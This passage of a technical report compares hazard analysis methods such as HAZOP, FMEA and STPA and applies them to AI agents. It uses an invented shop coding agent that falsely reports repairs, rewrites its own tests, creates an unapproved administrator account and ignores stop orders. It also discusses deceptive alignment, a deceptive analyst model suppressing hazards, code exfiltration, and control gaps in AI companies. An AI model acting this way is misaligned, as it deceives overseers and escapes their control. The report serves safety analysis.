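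Caseley and colleagues warn about this bias. In their example, one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20, all of which are also on the first team's list. The formula then gives a total of 30, so the first team appears to have found everything, but the second team may have been careless and found only the obvious hazards.

The error is worse for hazards that neither team can conceive of, because the estimate stays the same however many there are. If the defence equipment had ten of these, the counts would still be 40, 41 and 35, and the estimate would still be 46.9. The real total would be about 57, so the contractors would have found 70% and 72% of the hazards, not the 85% and 88% that the estimate implies.

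The formula therefore measures recall only among the hazards that both teams could have thought of. There is no sign that the contractors had a blind spot of this kind, but their figures could not have revealed one. The conditions that made the comparison fair, such as a common standard and similar experience, also made the teams more likely to overlook the same hazards. Two teams of software engineers could study the shop's coding agent, agree on 85% of their hazards and both leave out misaligned behaviour.

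Choosing dissimilar teams helps. If the second contractor had been able to think of those ten extra hazards and the first had not, the counts would have been 40, 51 and 35, and the estimate would have risen to 58.3, giving the first contractor good reason to worry. For the coding agent, a second team might include a fraud investigator, who is used to asking whether a report is true. The shop would learn more from disagreement between teams like these than from agreement between two groups of programmers.

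### Two workshops at a London clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) found much lower agreement in a similar comparison in healthcare. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* describes two workshops held on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The same facilitators ran both workshops, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

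One team used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators use guide words and prompts to ask what would happen if each step went wrong. The other used a version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) adapted for healthcare.

| | What-if group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
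| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

Even counting partial matches, fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the what-if list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all. Potts and colleagues made their own capture-recapture estimate, counting each partial match as half, of about 190 risks, compared with the roughly 110 that the two groups had listed together. Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

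The groups used different methods and had different members, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The participants were also new to these methods, and the FMEA session was shorter than experts often recommend. So the low overlap does not show that experienced analysts would disagree as much.

Potts and colleagues compared both groups' lists with earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and the minutes of the clinic's governance board. Those sources pointed to communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. Its list included only a narrower problem, that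 staff might fail to make sure a patient understood a new dose.

Some of these omissions could be due to chance, since the estimate allows for about 80 risks that both groups missed. But several lie outside the task diagram that both groups started from, which covered only steps under the clinic's direct control. Potts and colleagues think this choice of scope considerably influenced the results.

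The same could easily happen with the coding agent if both teams worked from a diagram of data flows. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly in case the scope needs to change. This takes almost no effort, and it would have kept a record of the subject that was set aside.

### The omitted doses

Incident reports sometimes expose hazards that both teams miss. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked the work of two FMEA groups from large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. The groups had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. An observer who followed pharmacists, nurses and doctors at work confirmed that both groups had mapped the main steps correctly.

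The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents from three years. Thirteen (59%) were of types that the groups had listed. Neither group had listed the types behind the other nine. Seven of these were omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of failure, and two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route.

The groups probably overlooked missed doses because nothing in the procedure made them ask about them. A lack of imagination is an unlikely cause, since every nurse knows that patients sometimes miss a dose. In a HAZOP, applying the guide word "no" to "dose" would have identified the omission in seconds. This is an advantage of guide words, but only when somebody has chosen the right attribute.

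The 59% is a rough figure because reporting systems catch only a small proportion of incidents. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system detected about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' records. Staff may also report missed doses more often than subtler errors, because a missed dose leaves a gap on a chart.

### The case for experienced teams

The most optimistic figures come from the Process Improvement Institute, which says it has run experiments at several sites where two equally expert teams each carried out a HAZOP of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the misses were independent, both teams would overlook 1 in 400 major scenarios (0.05 × 0.05).

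The consultancy is paid to lead HAZOPs, so it has an interest in the method looking good, and it gives these figures without the underlying data. The figures are still believable because they are close to the final results of the defence project, and experts would be expected to agree more than pharmacists trying a new technique for an afternoon.

The consultancy's 5% figure applies only if the team has a fully competent leader, experts from the unit under study and reasonably up-to-date drawings, and analyses start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately. The consultancy says that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not cover those non-routine operations properly. The 5% therefore describes HAZOP at its best, and most studies fall short of that.

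A company studying an AI agent today would struggle to meet the first two conditions. Few people have led a HAZOP of a coding agent, and the nearest equivalent to an expert from the unit would be someone from the company that trained the model. The once-in-400 figure also holds only if the teams miss hazards independently, and a shared blind spot would make them miss the same ones.

### Language models as further analysts

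A language model is the cheapest second analyst available. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same prompt and the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments. The cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one US cent. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, yet only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

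These results are compatible because HAZOP worksheets use much the same vocabulary, so a model can write convincingly about a blocked valve and a high-level alarm without being right about the ones in the system being analysed. Similarity is also a poor measure because a valid hazard that the experts had overlooked would make a model's worksheet less similar to theirs and so lower its score.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o and other models that are now well behind the best, but newer ones still have trouble with context. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often wrote plausible accounts of hazards, but a major source of failure was leaving out critical details of the situation. For example, a model might describe headlights going out without mentioning that the road is unlit. The models were also weak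 at assigning the industry's standard risk classes, with a best score of 0.261, where 1 is perfect.

How people use a model also matters. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, just asking for a list does not suit safety engineering, and the output is often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, used ChatGPT with expert feedback on four risk analyses of machinery. After several rounds, its answers agreed with the reference analyses, and it added further scenarios. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioners. In any such test, an expert who keeps correcting a model until it is right may likewise have supplied the answer.

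The best evidence that language models widen the search comes from *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that plans radiotherapy for cancer. Experts had already analysed the software twice and found 68 failure modes in one type of treatment plan and 290 in the wider workflow. Nair and colleagues then used four language models to look for anything those analyses had missed. The models produced 190 candidates, of which the team removed 67 as duplicates and 44 as irrelevant or too vague, leaving 79 new failure modes.

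Only three of these passed an earlier study's threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility among staff. In the highest-risk one, users skip a manual quality check because they assume that the software or a colleague has already done it. The earlier experts had recorded a similar failure but attributed it to too much trust in automation. Even so, the four methods in the Finnish study were worst at finding hazards of management and responsibility, so a model can usefully contribute here.

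Nair and colleagues did not compare the models with a fresh team of people. Judging by the clinic workshops, almost any second group would probably produce dozens of new entries, so some of the 79 may reflect a second look more than any special ability of the models. The specialists also chose the prompts, some of which steered the models towards particular risks such as neural-network errors, so the list is a joint product of people and software. On balance, the study supports using models to extend an analysis that people have already done. It is much weaker evidence that a model would introduce a kind of hazard its users had never considered.

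### Who should go first

A model's list can also narrow what people look for. *The Competence Shadow* gives several reasons. Reviewers tend to think within the model's categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt their own ideas if the model did not list them. Managers may also cut the time for analysis once a model can produce a first draft in minutes. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had system experts review a model's study of a portable water production system for coverage, among other things. Anyone who judges coverage this way has already read the model's analysis.

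*The Competence Shadow* puts numbers on these effects, though they are illustrative values and not measurements. A person working alone finds 85% of hazards and the model finds 65%. If the person only reviews the model's list, together they find 68%, which is worse than the person alone. If three people and the model work separately and then combine their lists, they find 88%:

1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 ≈ 0.88.

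The 0.12 is the share of hazards lost to blind spots that all the analysts share. The last term is the chance that everyone misses a hazard for unrelated reasons, which is less than 0.001. Nearly all misses therefore come from shared blind spots, and increasing the number of analysts from three to ten would still leave the share of hazards found at 88%.

A third arrangement, in which one person finishes an analysis before asking the model for gaps, scores 90%. But its formula has no separate term for shared blind spots, so its small lead over the other one means little. Letting people go first still seems sensible, because it preserves the ideas they would have had on their own.

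### When the analyst shares the fault

If the online shop uses a language model to carry out a HAZOP of its coding agent, and the agent runs on the same model, that model may itself have the fault the shop is looking for.

In the nearest published test, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, language models carried out an STPA of the software tool that uses them to write safety analyses. They raised sensible hazards, including missing records, unannounced changes of model version, invented safety standards and instructions hidden in a system description by an attacker. Without the tool's list of safety principles, a pair of weaker models still raised some of these hazards and covered an average of 4.7 of the eight themes specific to AI tools over three runs. Models can therefore think of some AI-specific hazards without a reminder.

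None of those eight themes or the tool's other 21 principles mentions a model that misleads its users on purpose, and neither do the nine hazards that the paper prints from the tool's list of 15. An invented standard appears there as an error, and the deliberate suppression of a hazard appears as the work of an outsider who tampered with the input. Both fit familiar categories, faulty design and attack. In the main analysis, the model filled all 156 slots that the tool had created for possible unsafe control actions, so prompt coverage was complete.

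The omission may have an innocent explanation. The researchers designed the tool around traceability and reproducibility, and the models may have followed that emphasis. A current model was probably trained on a lot of text about deceptive AI, and might well list deception as a hazard if the shop described its agent as a worker who reports to a reviewer. A model could then be better at finding this hazard than an engineer who has never come across the idea.

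A model that does behave deceptively is a harder case. It could leave out the row about false reports, or attribute them to a misread log and recommend a clearer log format. To a reviewer, this would look exactly like the innocent diagnosis a tired human team might make.

Running the same model again does not check for this, and it would make the capture-recapture result misleadingly good. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same 128 unsafe control actions on every run. Treating two of those runs as independent teams gives an estimated total of 128 × 128 / 128 = 128, which implies that the model found everything. A model from another supplier is a better choice for the second analysis, since the five models in that study produced from about 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system on ordinary equipment. But developers train their models on much of the same text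 and often with similar methods, so two suppliers' models may still share a fault.

Before any model is given the task, the shop's own staff should therefore write down what the agent may touch, what it must report and who can stop it. They can then ask models from different suppliers for additions, and have a person check every "not applicable" answer about the agent's reports and its response to a stop order. For the coding agent, that is a few dozen answers at most.

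## Control-based analysis (STPA) compared with older methods

The methods in the Finnish study, including HAZOP and FMEA, were worst at finding causes involving people and information. STPA focuses on commands and feedback, and its supporters say it finds what the older methods find and more. If they are right, it would be the natural choice for analyzing an AI agent, which can do harm even when every part works.

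### The four steps, on a train door

John Thomas demonstrates STPA on a controller that opens and closes train doors in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*. He wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Nancy Leveson, who developed the method.

Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the train door example, the losses are injuries and deaths. Thomas lists three hazards: the doors could close on someone, they could open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or people could be unable to get out in an emergency.

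The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what carries them out and what information comes back. The door controller sends commands to a motor. Sensors report the position of the doors and anything blocking them, and other inputs indicate whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. The controller stores this information in a "process model", a record of the train's current state that may be inaccurate.

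Analysts then work out when each command would be unsafe. For the doors, four conditions matter: motion, alignment with the platform, a person in the doorway and an emergency. If each has two values, there are 16 combinations to check. *An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial to which Leveson contributed, reduces these to six rows for a missing "open" command, because some conditions make others irrelevant. For example, keeping the doors shut on a moving train is safe whether or not it is passing a platform. The table shows the tutorial's main results for the "open" command, with the closest HAZOP guide words added.

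| STPA question | Closest guide words | When the "open" command is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Not given? | No | The train is at a platform and someone is stuck in the doorway, or it has stopped in an emergency |
| Wrongly given? | As well as, other than | The train is moving, or it has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency |
| Mistimed? | Early, late, before, after | The command comes too long after the train stops in an emergency |
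| Wrong duration? | More, less | Not applicable to a single command, though it would apply to braking |

This step also reveals a conflict. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors is hazardous and so is keeping them shut. Thomas's solution is to move passengers to other carriages, stop the train and then open the doors. An FMEA of the door's components would be unlikely to identify this conflict, because no component has failed.

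In the last step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would have no effect. Suppose the train's speed sensors count wheel turns, and the wheels lock on wet rails. The sensors correctly report that the wheels have stopped turning, but the controller's process model then wrongly shows the train at a standstill, so the controller opens the doors while the train is still sliding. Thomas lists control flaws to prompt this search, including late feedback and conflicting commands from two controllers.

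### Guide words for commands

As the table suggests, STPA's four questions are guide words. HAZOP teams usually apply their guide words to physical quantities such as flow, while STPA analysts apply theirs to commands. The two methods can be very similar. In the invented HAZOP of the coding agent, applying "no" to the agent's response to a stop order identified a failure in which the agent keeps working. An STPA analyst would find the same failure by considering a stop order that has no effect.

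Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, sees a larger difference. She describes HAZOP as limited to deviations in process variables, whereas STPA covers how those deviations are controlled and how that control could be flawed. Her description of HAZOP fits a typical chemical plant study, but not a HAZOP of a working procedure.

A more important difference is that a HAZOP team compares what happens with what the designer intended, while an STPA analyst compares it with the list of hazards. The analyst can therefore count a command as unsafe even when the controller gives it exactly as designed. This helps with cases such as the agent that removed the online shop's fraud check.

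### Leveson's case for a new method

Leveson argues, most recently in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that HAZOP, fault trees and similar methods rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents "that are no longer complete". These methods were built for equipment that breaks. Software does not wear out, and it contributes to accidents mostly by doing what its developers specified in a situation they had not considered.

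Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded, even though the safety devices had worked as designed.

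Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. People and software act on a model of the plant's state, and accidents happen when that model is wrong or their commands are inadequate. She says that STPA's loss scenarios include the failures and deviations that older methods find, as well as design flaws, software flaws, confused operators and poor management decisions. *An STPA Primer* had made a stronger claim, calling the causes that STPA identifies a "superset" of those from other techniques.

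The Moerdijk explosion supports Leveson's point about working parts, but it also suggests a limit to STPA. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests, so operators and designers thought a runaway reaction was impossible. Leveson analysed the accident after the explosion had shown that they were wrong. An STPA team working beforehand might well have listed a runaway reaction as a hazard but dismissed the catalyst reacting with ethylbenzene as a cause.

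### Do analysts find more with STPA?

In the most carefully controlled comparison, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Each of three groups of seven used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, each on a different system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

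| Average per method | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" of safety requirements | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, but "recall" is a misleading name for this measure. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from one method by the total from all three. The averages add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total includes duplicates. The first is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door. The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists and don't measure what all three methods missed. The study also had only nine group reports to compare, three for each method.

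Leveson made an earlier comparison herself, using the same kind of collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The research organisation MITRE had already drawn a fault tree for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It used nearly 300 boxes to cover one hazard, a near mid-air collision. Leveson considered it the best fault tree she had seen for a complex system that relies on software.

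Her STPA went further mainly because it continued where the fault tree stopped. One branch of the tree ended with a pilot taking the wrong action because of information on the cockpit display, which MITRE classed as a human-factors problem. Leveson went on to consider what information might be missing or misleading, and why. The tree also omitted the scenario behind the 2002 collision over Lake Constance, in which a pilot received conflicting instructions from the system and a ground controller, and followed the controller. Leveson conceded that she already knew about the accident and that hindsight might have helped her. She gives no count of STPA's findings to compare with the 300 boxes.

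The collision-avoidance system's designers had foreseen part of the problem. They knew that ground controllers could not see the system's instructions to pilots and that this might cause trouble, but they left it that way for technical reasons. A more complete analysis might not have changed their decision.

Evidence on the "superset" claim comes from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applied STPA to the backup cooling for a spent fuel pool and compared the results with the plant's existing risk model. That model contained four operator errors and, from an FMEA, 40 failure modes of 27 components. STPA identified all 40 failure modes and produced scenarios similar to the four operator errors.

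STPA also described the errors in more detail. The existing model has a single entry for an operator who either does not realise that the system is needed or fails to operate it. Koivisto's scenarios include an operator who connects the pump to an empty tank, perhaps because the instructions were wrong, which is more useful to someone rewriting the instructions. Koivisto still concluded that the benefits did not justify the extra time for this kind of risk assessment, and that FMEA was probably more effective for failures of single components.

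The system was not an ideal test for STPA because it has no automated control and workers open its valves by hand. Koivisto thought a more complex system might have shown the method's advantages better. The complete overlap with the FMEA is also less impressive because Koivisto does not report keeping the FMEA results out of sight during the STPA analysis.

A Canadian comparison had a similar outcome. A master's thesis by Song, described in Teikari's *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (2014), applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant that engineers had previously analysed with FMEA. STPA identified more hazards, failure modes and causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

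### Tests against a real accident

Longer lists are useful only if they include what later goes wrong. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the US electricity industry, tested for this by having experts in each method, including fault trees, event trees, HAZOP, FMEA and STPA, analyse a real nuclear plant design. An accident had already occurred on that design, but the experts did not know about it. Only STPA produced a scenario for the accident.

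Leveson reports this result in her chapter of *An STPA Primer*. Thomas confirms part of the design but does not give the outcome. He calls the trial a "blind study" and identifies the system as high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps emergency water into a reactor. Teikari repeats the outcome in a Finnish review, citing the tutorial. The claim that only STPA succeeded therefore rests on a short paragraph by the method's developer. That paragraph does not give team sizes, hours, or how many other hazards each method found or missed.

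The institute concluded from its research, more cautiously, that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, responded by combining STPA with fault tree analysis. This doesn't contradict Leveson's account, because a method can find an accident that the others miss and still overlook some hazards itself.

Leveson now considers a different study the most scientific comparison with HAZOP. Jamal and colleagues published it in 2022, and *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* describes it in some detail. A qualified team had done a HAZOP of the carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant before the plant started up. The HAZOP generated 436 recommended actions but did not identify that a gas supply valve needed to close when another unit shut down automatically. This omission contributed to a hydrogen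 fire.

A separate team then applied STPA using only information from before start-up and without knowing about the fire. It identified the causes of the incident and the corrections the plant made afterwards. The team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. This is encouraging because STPA was the slowest method in the Stuttgart experiment.

This is good evidence that STPA can find something important that a competent HAZOP misses. It is much weaker evidence that STPA finds more overall, because the comparison used an incident that the HAZOP was already known to have missed. Suppose each method would catch 70 out of 100 accidents and their misses are independent. In a study of only the 30 accidents that HAZOP misses, STPA would catch 21 and HAZOP none, although the two methods are equally good.

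The same problem affects a comparison from medicine that Leveson also cites in the tutorial. A team spent a year on an FMEA of a blood gas analyser and found 75 hazardous scenarios, but not the one that later led the US Food and Drug Administration to recall the device. One person using STPA found 175 scenarios in two weeks, including nine that led to the behaviour behind the recall. A fair test would also include devices where the FMEA had caught the problem, but those are much less likely to end in a recall that a researcher could study.

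### Who ran the comparisons

Researchers with an interest in STPA were involved in most of these comparisons, though not all.

| Comparison | What the STPA analysts did not know | Connection with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart students | The hypotheses | A member of the research group was developing STPA software |
| Institute's nuclear trial | The accident | Thomas lists it among the applications of his formal version of STPA |
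| Fertiliser plant | The incident | Thomas was apparently a co-author |
| Collision avoidance | Nothing relevant | Leveson developed the method |
| Loviisa | No blinding reported | None apparent; the plant's owner funded the work |
| Darlington | No blinding reported | None apparent |

Three of the six comparisons were blind in some respect, but in only two was a real accident hidden from the analysts. STPA most clearly outperformed the older methods in those two, and this report relies on Leveson's account of both results. In the two comparisons with no apparent link to her group, at Loviisa and Darlington, STPA added detail but little of importance. Teikari had already noted in 2014 that few applications of STPA had been done without direct involvement from Leveson or her students.

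This pattern may have causes other than bias. Leveson complains that published comparisons often compare expert HAZOP teams with people new to STPA, on systems too simple to need it. The Loviisa and Darlington studies were both master's theses, and the Loviisa system was simple by Koivisto's own account. Experienced analysts working on complicated software might well have found more. Advocates are also the people most likely to know how to use a new method properly.

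Leveson herself says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that researchers need to do more. On the present evidence, STPA probably finds causes that the older methods tend to miss, especially in software, feedback and coordination. There is much less support for the claim that it also finds everything the older methods find. Testing that claim would require several blind teams using each method and a full count of what each team missed.

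### More causes, or new kinds of hazard?

Scenario counts can exaggerate the difference between methods. Koivisto notes that the number of loss scenarios depends heavily on how readily the analyst combines similar causes. One analyst might record "the operator opens the wrong valve" once, while another records it three times, for a misleading label, a faulty instruction and a misheard order. The 175 scenarios for the blood gas analyser could therefore contain many more ideas than the FMEA's 75, or only slightly more.

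In the Stuttgart experiment, STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA (0.443 ÷ 0.326) but covered only about 11% more types of requirement (0.70 ÷ 0.63). These figures give a rough indication of how much of the extra output was new in kind. Even the 11% may overstate STPA's advantage, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took some of their types from Leveson's own classification of control flaws.

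Some of the additional findings have mattered. In one of STPA's first industrial uses, two people spent three months looking for ways a new US missile defence system could launch by accident. The system had already been through the standard analyses. According to *An STPA Primer*, they found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment for six months to fix them. In many of the scenarios, every component was working exactly as intended. An FMEA is poorly suited to finding causes such as missing cases in the software's requirements and subtle timing errors between components.

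But they are new kinds of cause for a hazard, inadvertent launch, that was known from the start. Likewise, the collision-avoidance study took its hazard from the existing fault tree, and at Loviisa, Koivisto defined one loss (melting fuel) and two hazards before drawing the control structure. Song's thesis is a partial exception because it counted additional hazards as well as causes, though none was especially significant.

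Koivisto reports that the US nuclear regulator sees STPA as most valuable for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks nobody has recognised before. This is plausible if the term means unrecognised routes to a known disaster. The comparisons with older methods offer very little evidence that STPA helps analysts find kinds of disaster they had not thought of.

### What this means for an AI agent

STPA starts from losses and hazards rather than faulty parts, and that starting point suits an agent whose parts all work. Suppose the online shop lists lost sales as a loss and "customers cannot pay" as a hazard. The reviewer's command to close the repair ticket is then unsafe whenever the checkout page is still broken. An analyst asking why the reviewer would give that command soon comes to the coding agent's report, since the reviewer relies on it. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether the agent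 meant to mislead anyone because, as Leveson notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, STPA covers intentional and unintentional causes without distinguishing between them.

The administrator account that the agent creates for itself is harder for STPA to find. Creating the account does not stop customers from paying, so it is not unsafe under the shop's list of hazards. It would be unsafe if the list also included a hazard such as "the agent has access that nobody approved" or "staff cannot stop the agent". STPA relies on the people with a stake in the system to write this list before the four questions are asked.

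## Hazard analyses of language models and the agents built on them

An STPA of the online shop's coding agent reveals the unneeded administrator account only if somebody has already listed unapproved access as a hazard. The same problem affects what hazard analyses of language models show. When a study of an AI agent ends by discussing deception, the method may have led the analysts there, or they may have started with deception and used the method to work out its causes.

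Readers can tell whether a method led analysts to misaligned behaviour by looking at what the analysts had written down before they used their first prompt. The behaviour can enter a study through the list of hazards, the description of the system or the prompts themselves. Including it early is reasonable if the purpose is to find causes, but such a study can't show that the method would have led analysts to the behaviour without that input. The five studies discussed here are examples, not a full survey.

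### Starting with the danger

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explicitly address misaligned behaviour in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They criticise AI researchers for basing safety cases mainly on tests of a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries build the argument from the start of design.

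In their own example, Feakins and colleagues take two hazardous events as given: output that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while holding other aims. They then argue that controls during development, at deployment and afterwards keep each risk low enough. Their diagram of the argument has a box for confidence that the list of events is complete, but all the evidence in the diagram concerns the two events already on the list. They acknowledge this gap, writing that safety management always begins with scoping the system and identifying hazards, and that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers of the most capable models should identify.

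Mylius also starts from a known danger, using a borrowed scenario in which an AI company uses a language-model agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The agent might try to send confidential code outside the company. Mylius assumes that earlier threat modelling has produced a list of 18 hazards, and follows one through the four steps of STPA.

The analysis also identified human causes. Managers in a hurry to finish a project might delay a shutdown, and security staff might lack the authority to insist on one. Designers might assume that a safeguard had worked when they had no way to check. An earlier outline of a safety case for the same scenario had not spelled out these factors. The comparison slightly overstates STPA's advantage, because the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

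### Prompts written with the danger in mind

Barrett and colleagues introduced misaligned behaviour later in the process. They wrote a table of prompts, or "guidewords", for the last step of STPA, when analysts look for the reasons behind an unsafe command. Each row links a general flaw in a control loop to a characteristic of AI that could produce it. For example, the table pairs inaccurate feedback with deception, and resistance to shutdown with instrumental goals, which are aims, such as staying switched on, that help with many other aims.

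The team also writes that the framework does not attempt to address alignment, although about half of the 16 loss scenarios in the main discussion describe an AI that pursues other aims or disregards instructions. The team probably means that the framework helps engineers think through what happens to a control loop when an AI's aims are wrong, but offers no way of giving the AI the right aims.

Barrett and colleagues tried out the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor suspects' chats for bomb plots. One general row covers an AI that ranks its goals differently from the people in charge. In the example, the agent has learned in training to value privacy, so it doesn't raise an alarm when that would identify someone. Another row led to an agent that ignores an instruction to flag a certain term because it expects many false alarms. The agent may be right,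 in which case overseers who force it to comply make an attack more likely to be missed. Neither agent is malicious, so an engineer who thought of misaligned AI only as scheming could easily miss both failures.

The table therefore seems useful for turning a general worry into specific scenarios. But each scenario came from a row already in the table, so the example doesn't show that an STPA analysis would have produced them without it. The same team wrote the table and the example, and didn't test how much the table helps by having other engineers analyse the agency with and without the prompts. The team also limited the table to a single human-supervised system in operation, which excludes groups of agents and systems that modify their own training.

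### Nothing put in and nothing found

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and applies it to three systems. One warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, another doses insulin for people with diabetes, and the third generates images that artists use for storyboards. The analysis does not start from misaligned behaviour, and it widens the usual list of losses to include others, such as loss of privacy and creativity.

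The unsafe control actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination. As with CISA's three categories, none of these clearly covers a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. In the main text, misaligned behaviour appears in neither the starting material nor the results.

This is only weak evidence against STPA, because none of the three systems was an agent that edits files and reports on its own work. The insulin system comes closest. It learns from rewards, so it could learn the wrong aim in the same way as the underwater vehicle's planner. The lead researcher met two specialists in this kind of learning every month for eight months, so expertise was available. Yet the main example of an unsafe action in that system is a pump that fails to release enough insulin.

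Rismani and colleagues found one kind of cause that they consider specific to AI. A model's abilities can change through retraining, updates or wider use faster than its safeguards do. An engineer could reach that conclusion without suspecting the model of wrongdoing. It also appears in the most detailed of the five studies.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to a coding agent that a generic AI company uses for its own work. They based the company on published safety frameworks, developers' risk reports and legislation, and assumed that it already had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, human code review and, for at least some agents, restricted working environments.

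They define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit matters because a company that can undo any change within a week has still lost control if the serious harm happens within an hour.

The team listed six losses: intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. It then identified eight hazards that could lead to them. The examples from the online shop in this table are invented:

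| Hazard in the AI company | What it might look like in the online shop |
|---|---|
| The agent has permissions its task does not require | It still has an administrator account after the repair |
| People accept its work without an effective independent check | The reviewer relies on tests that the agent can edit |
| Automated tools alone filter important feedback before a person sees it | A summary leaves out the rewritten test |
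| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy | The supplier provides a stronger model and the shop keeps its old rules |
| The task goes beyond what anyone has validated the system for | The shop asks it to redesign the fraud check |
| The agent works faster than people can detect and stop a problem | It edits 40 files before anyone reads the first alert |
| The agent influences the criteria or tools for judging its safety | It writes the checks for its own future repairs |
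| Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | The checkout page no longer works without it |

The first hazard is the one missing from the shop's own STPA. One of the team's safety constraints requires the company to remove any accounts created with excess permissions. None of the eight hazards mentions deception or an agent with its own aims, so this study is harder to classify than the others.

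### Finding missing controllers in published plans

Analysts use System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check a system's plans for missing controllers before the details are worked out. C. H. Fleming described the method in a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts convert a written description of how people intend to run the system into control loops, recording who gives each command, what the command acts on and what information comes back. They then check whether each loop is complete, whether every safety responsibility belongs to someone and whether the controllers coordinate, and they count any missing element as a finding.

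AI companies do not publish a single document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from their sources. It produced 15 controllers, 21 control relationships and about 50 points about completeness or consistency.

Four control actions had no named controller: pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it falls, maintaining the rules on the model's access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The published plans mention the ability to pause or restrict a model, for example, but do not identify who would decide to do so. The plans also describe several mechanisms that enforce rules, such as limits on which commands an agent may run, without identifying who writes the rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice when many reasonable exceptions have added up to a very loose policy.

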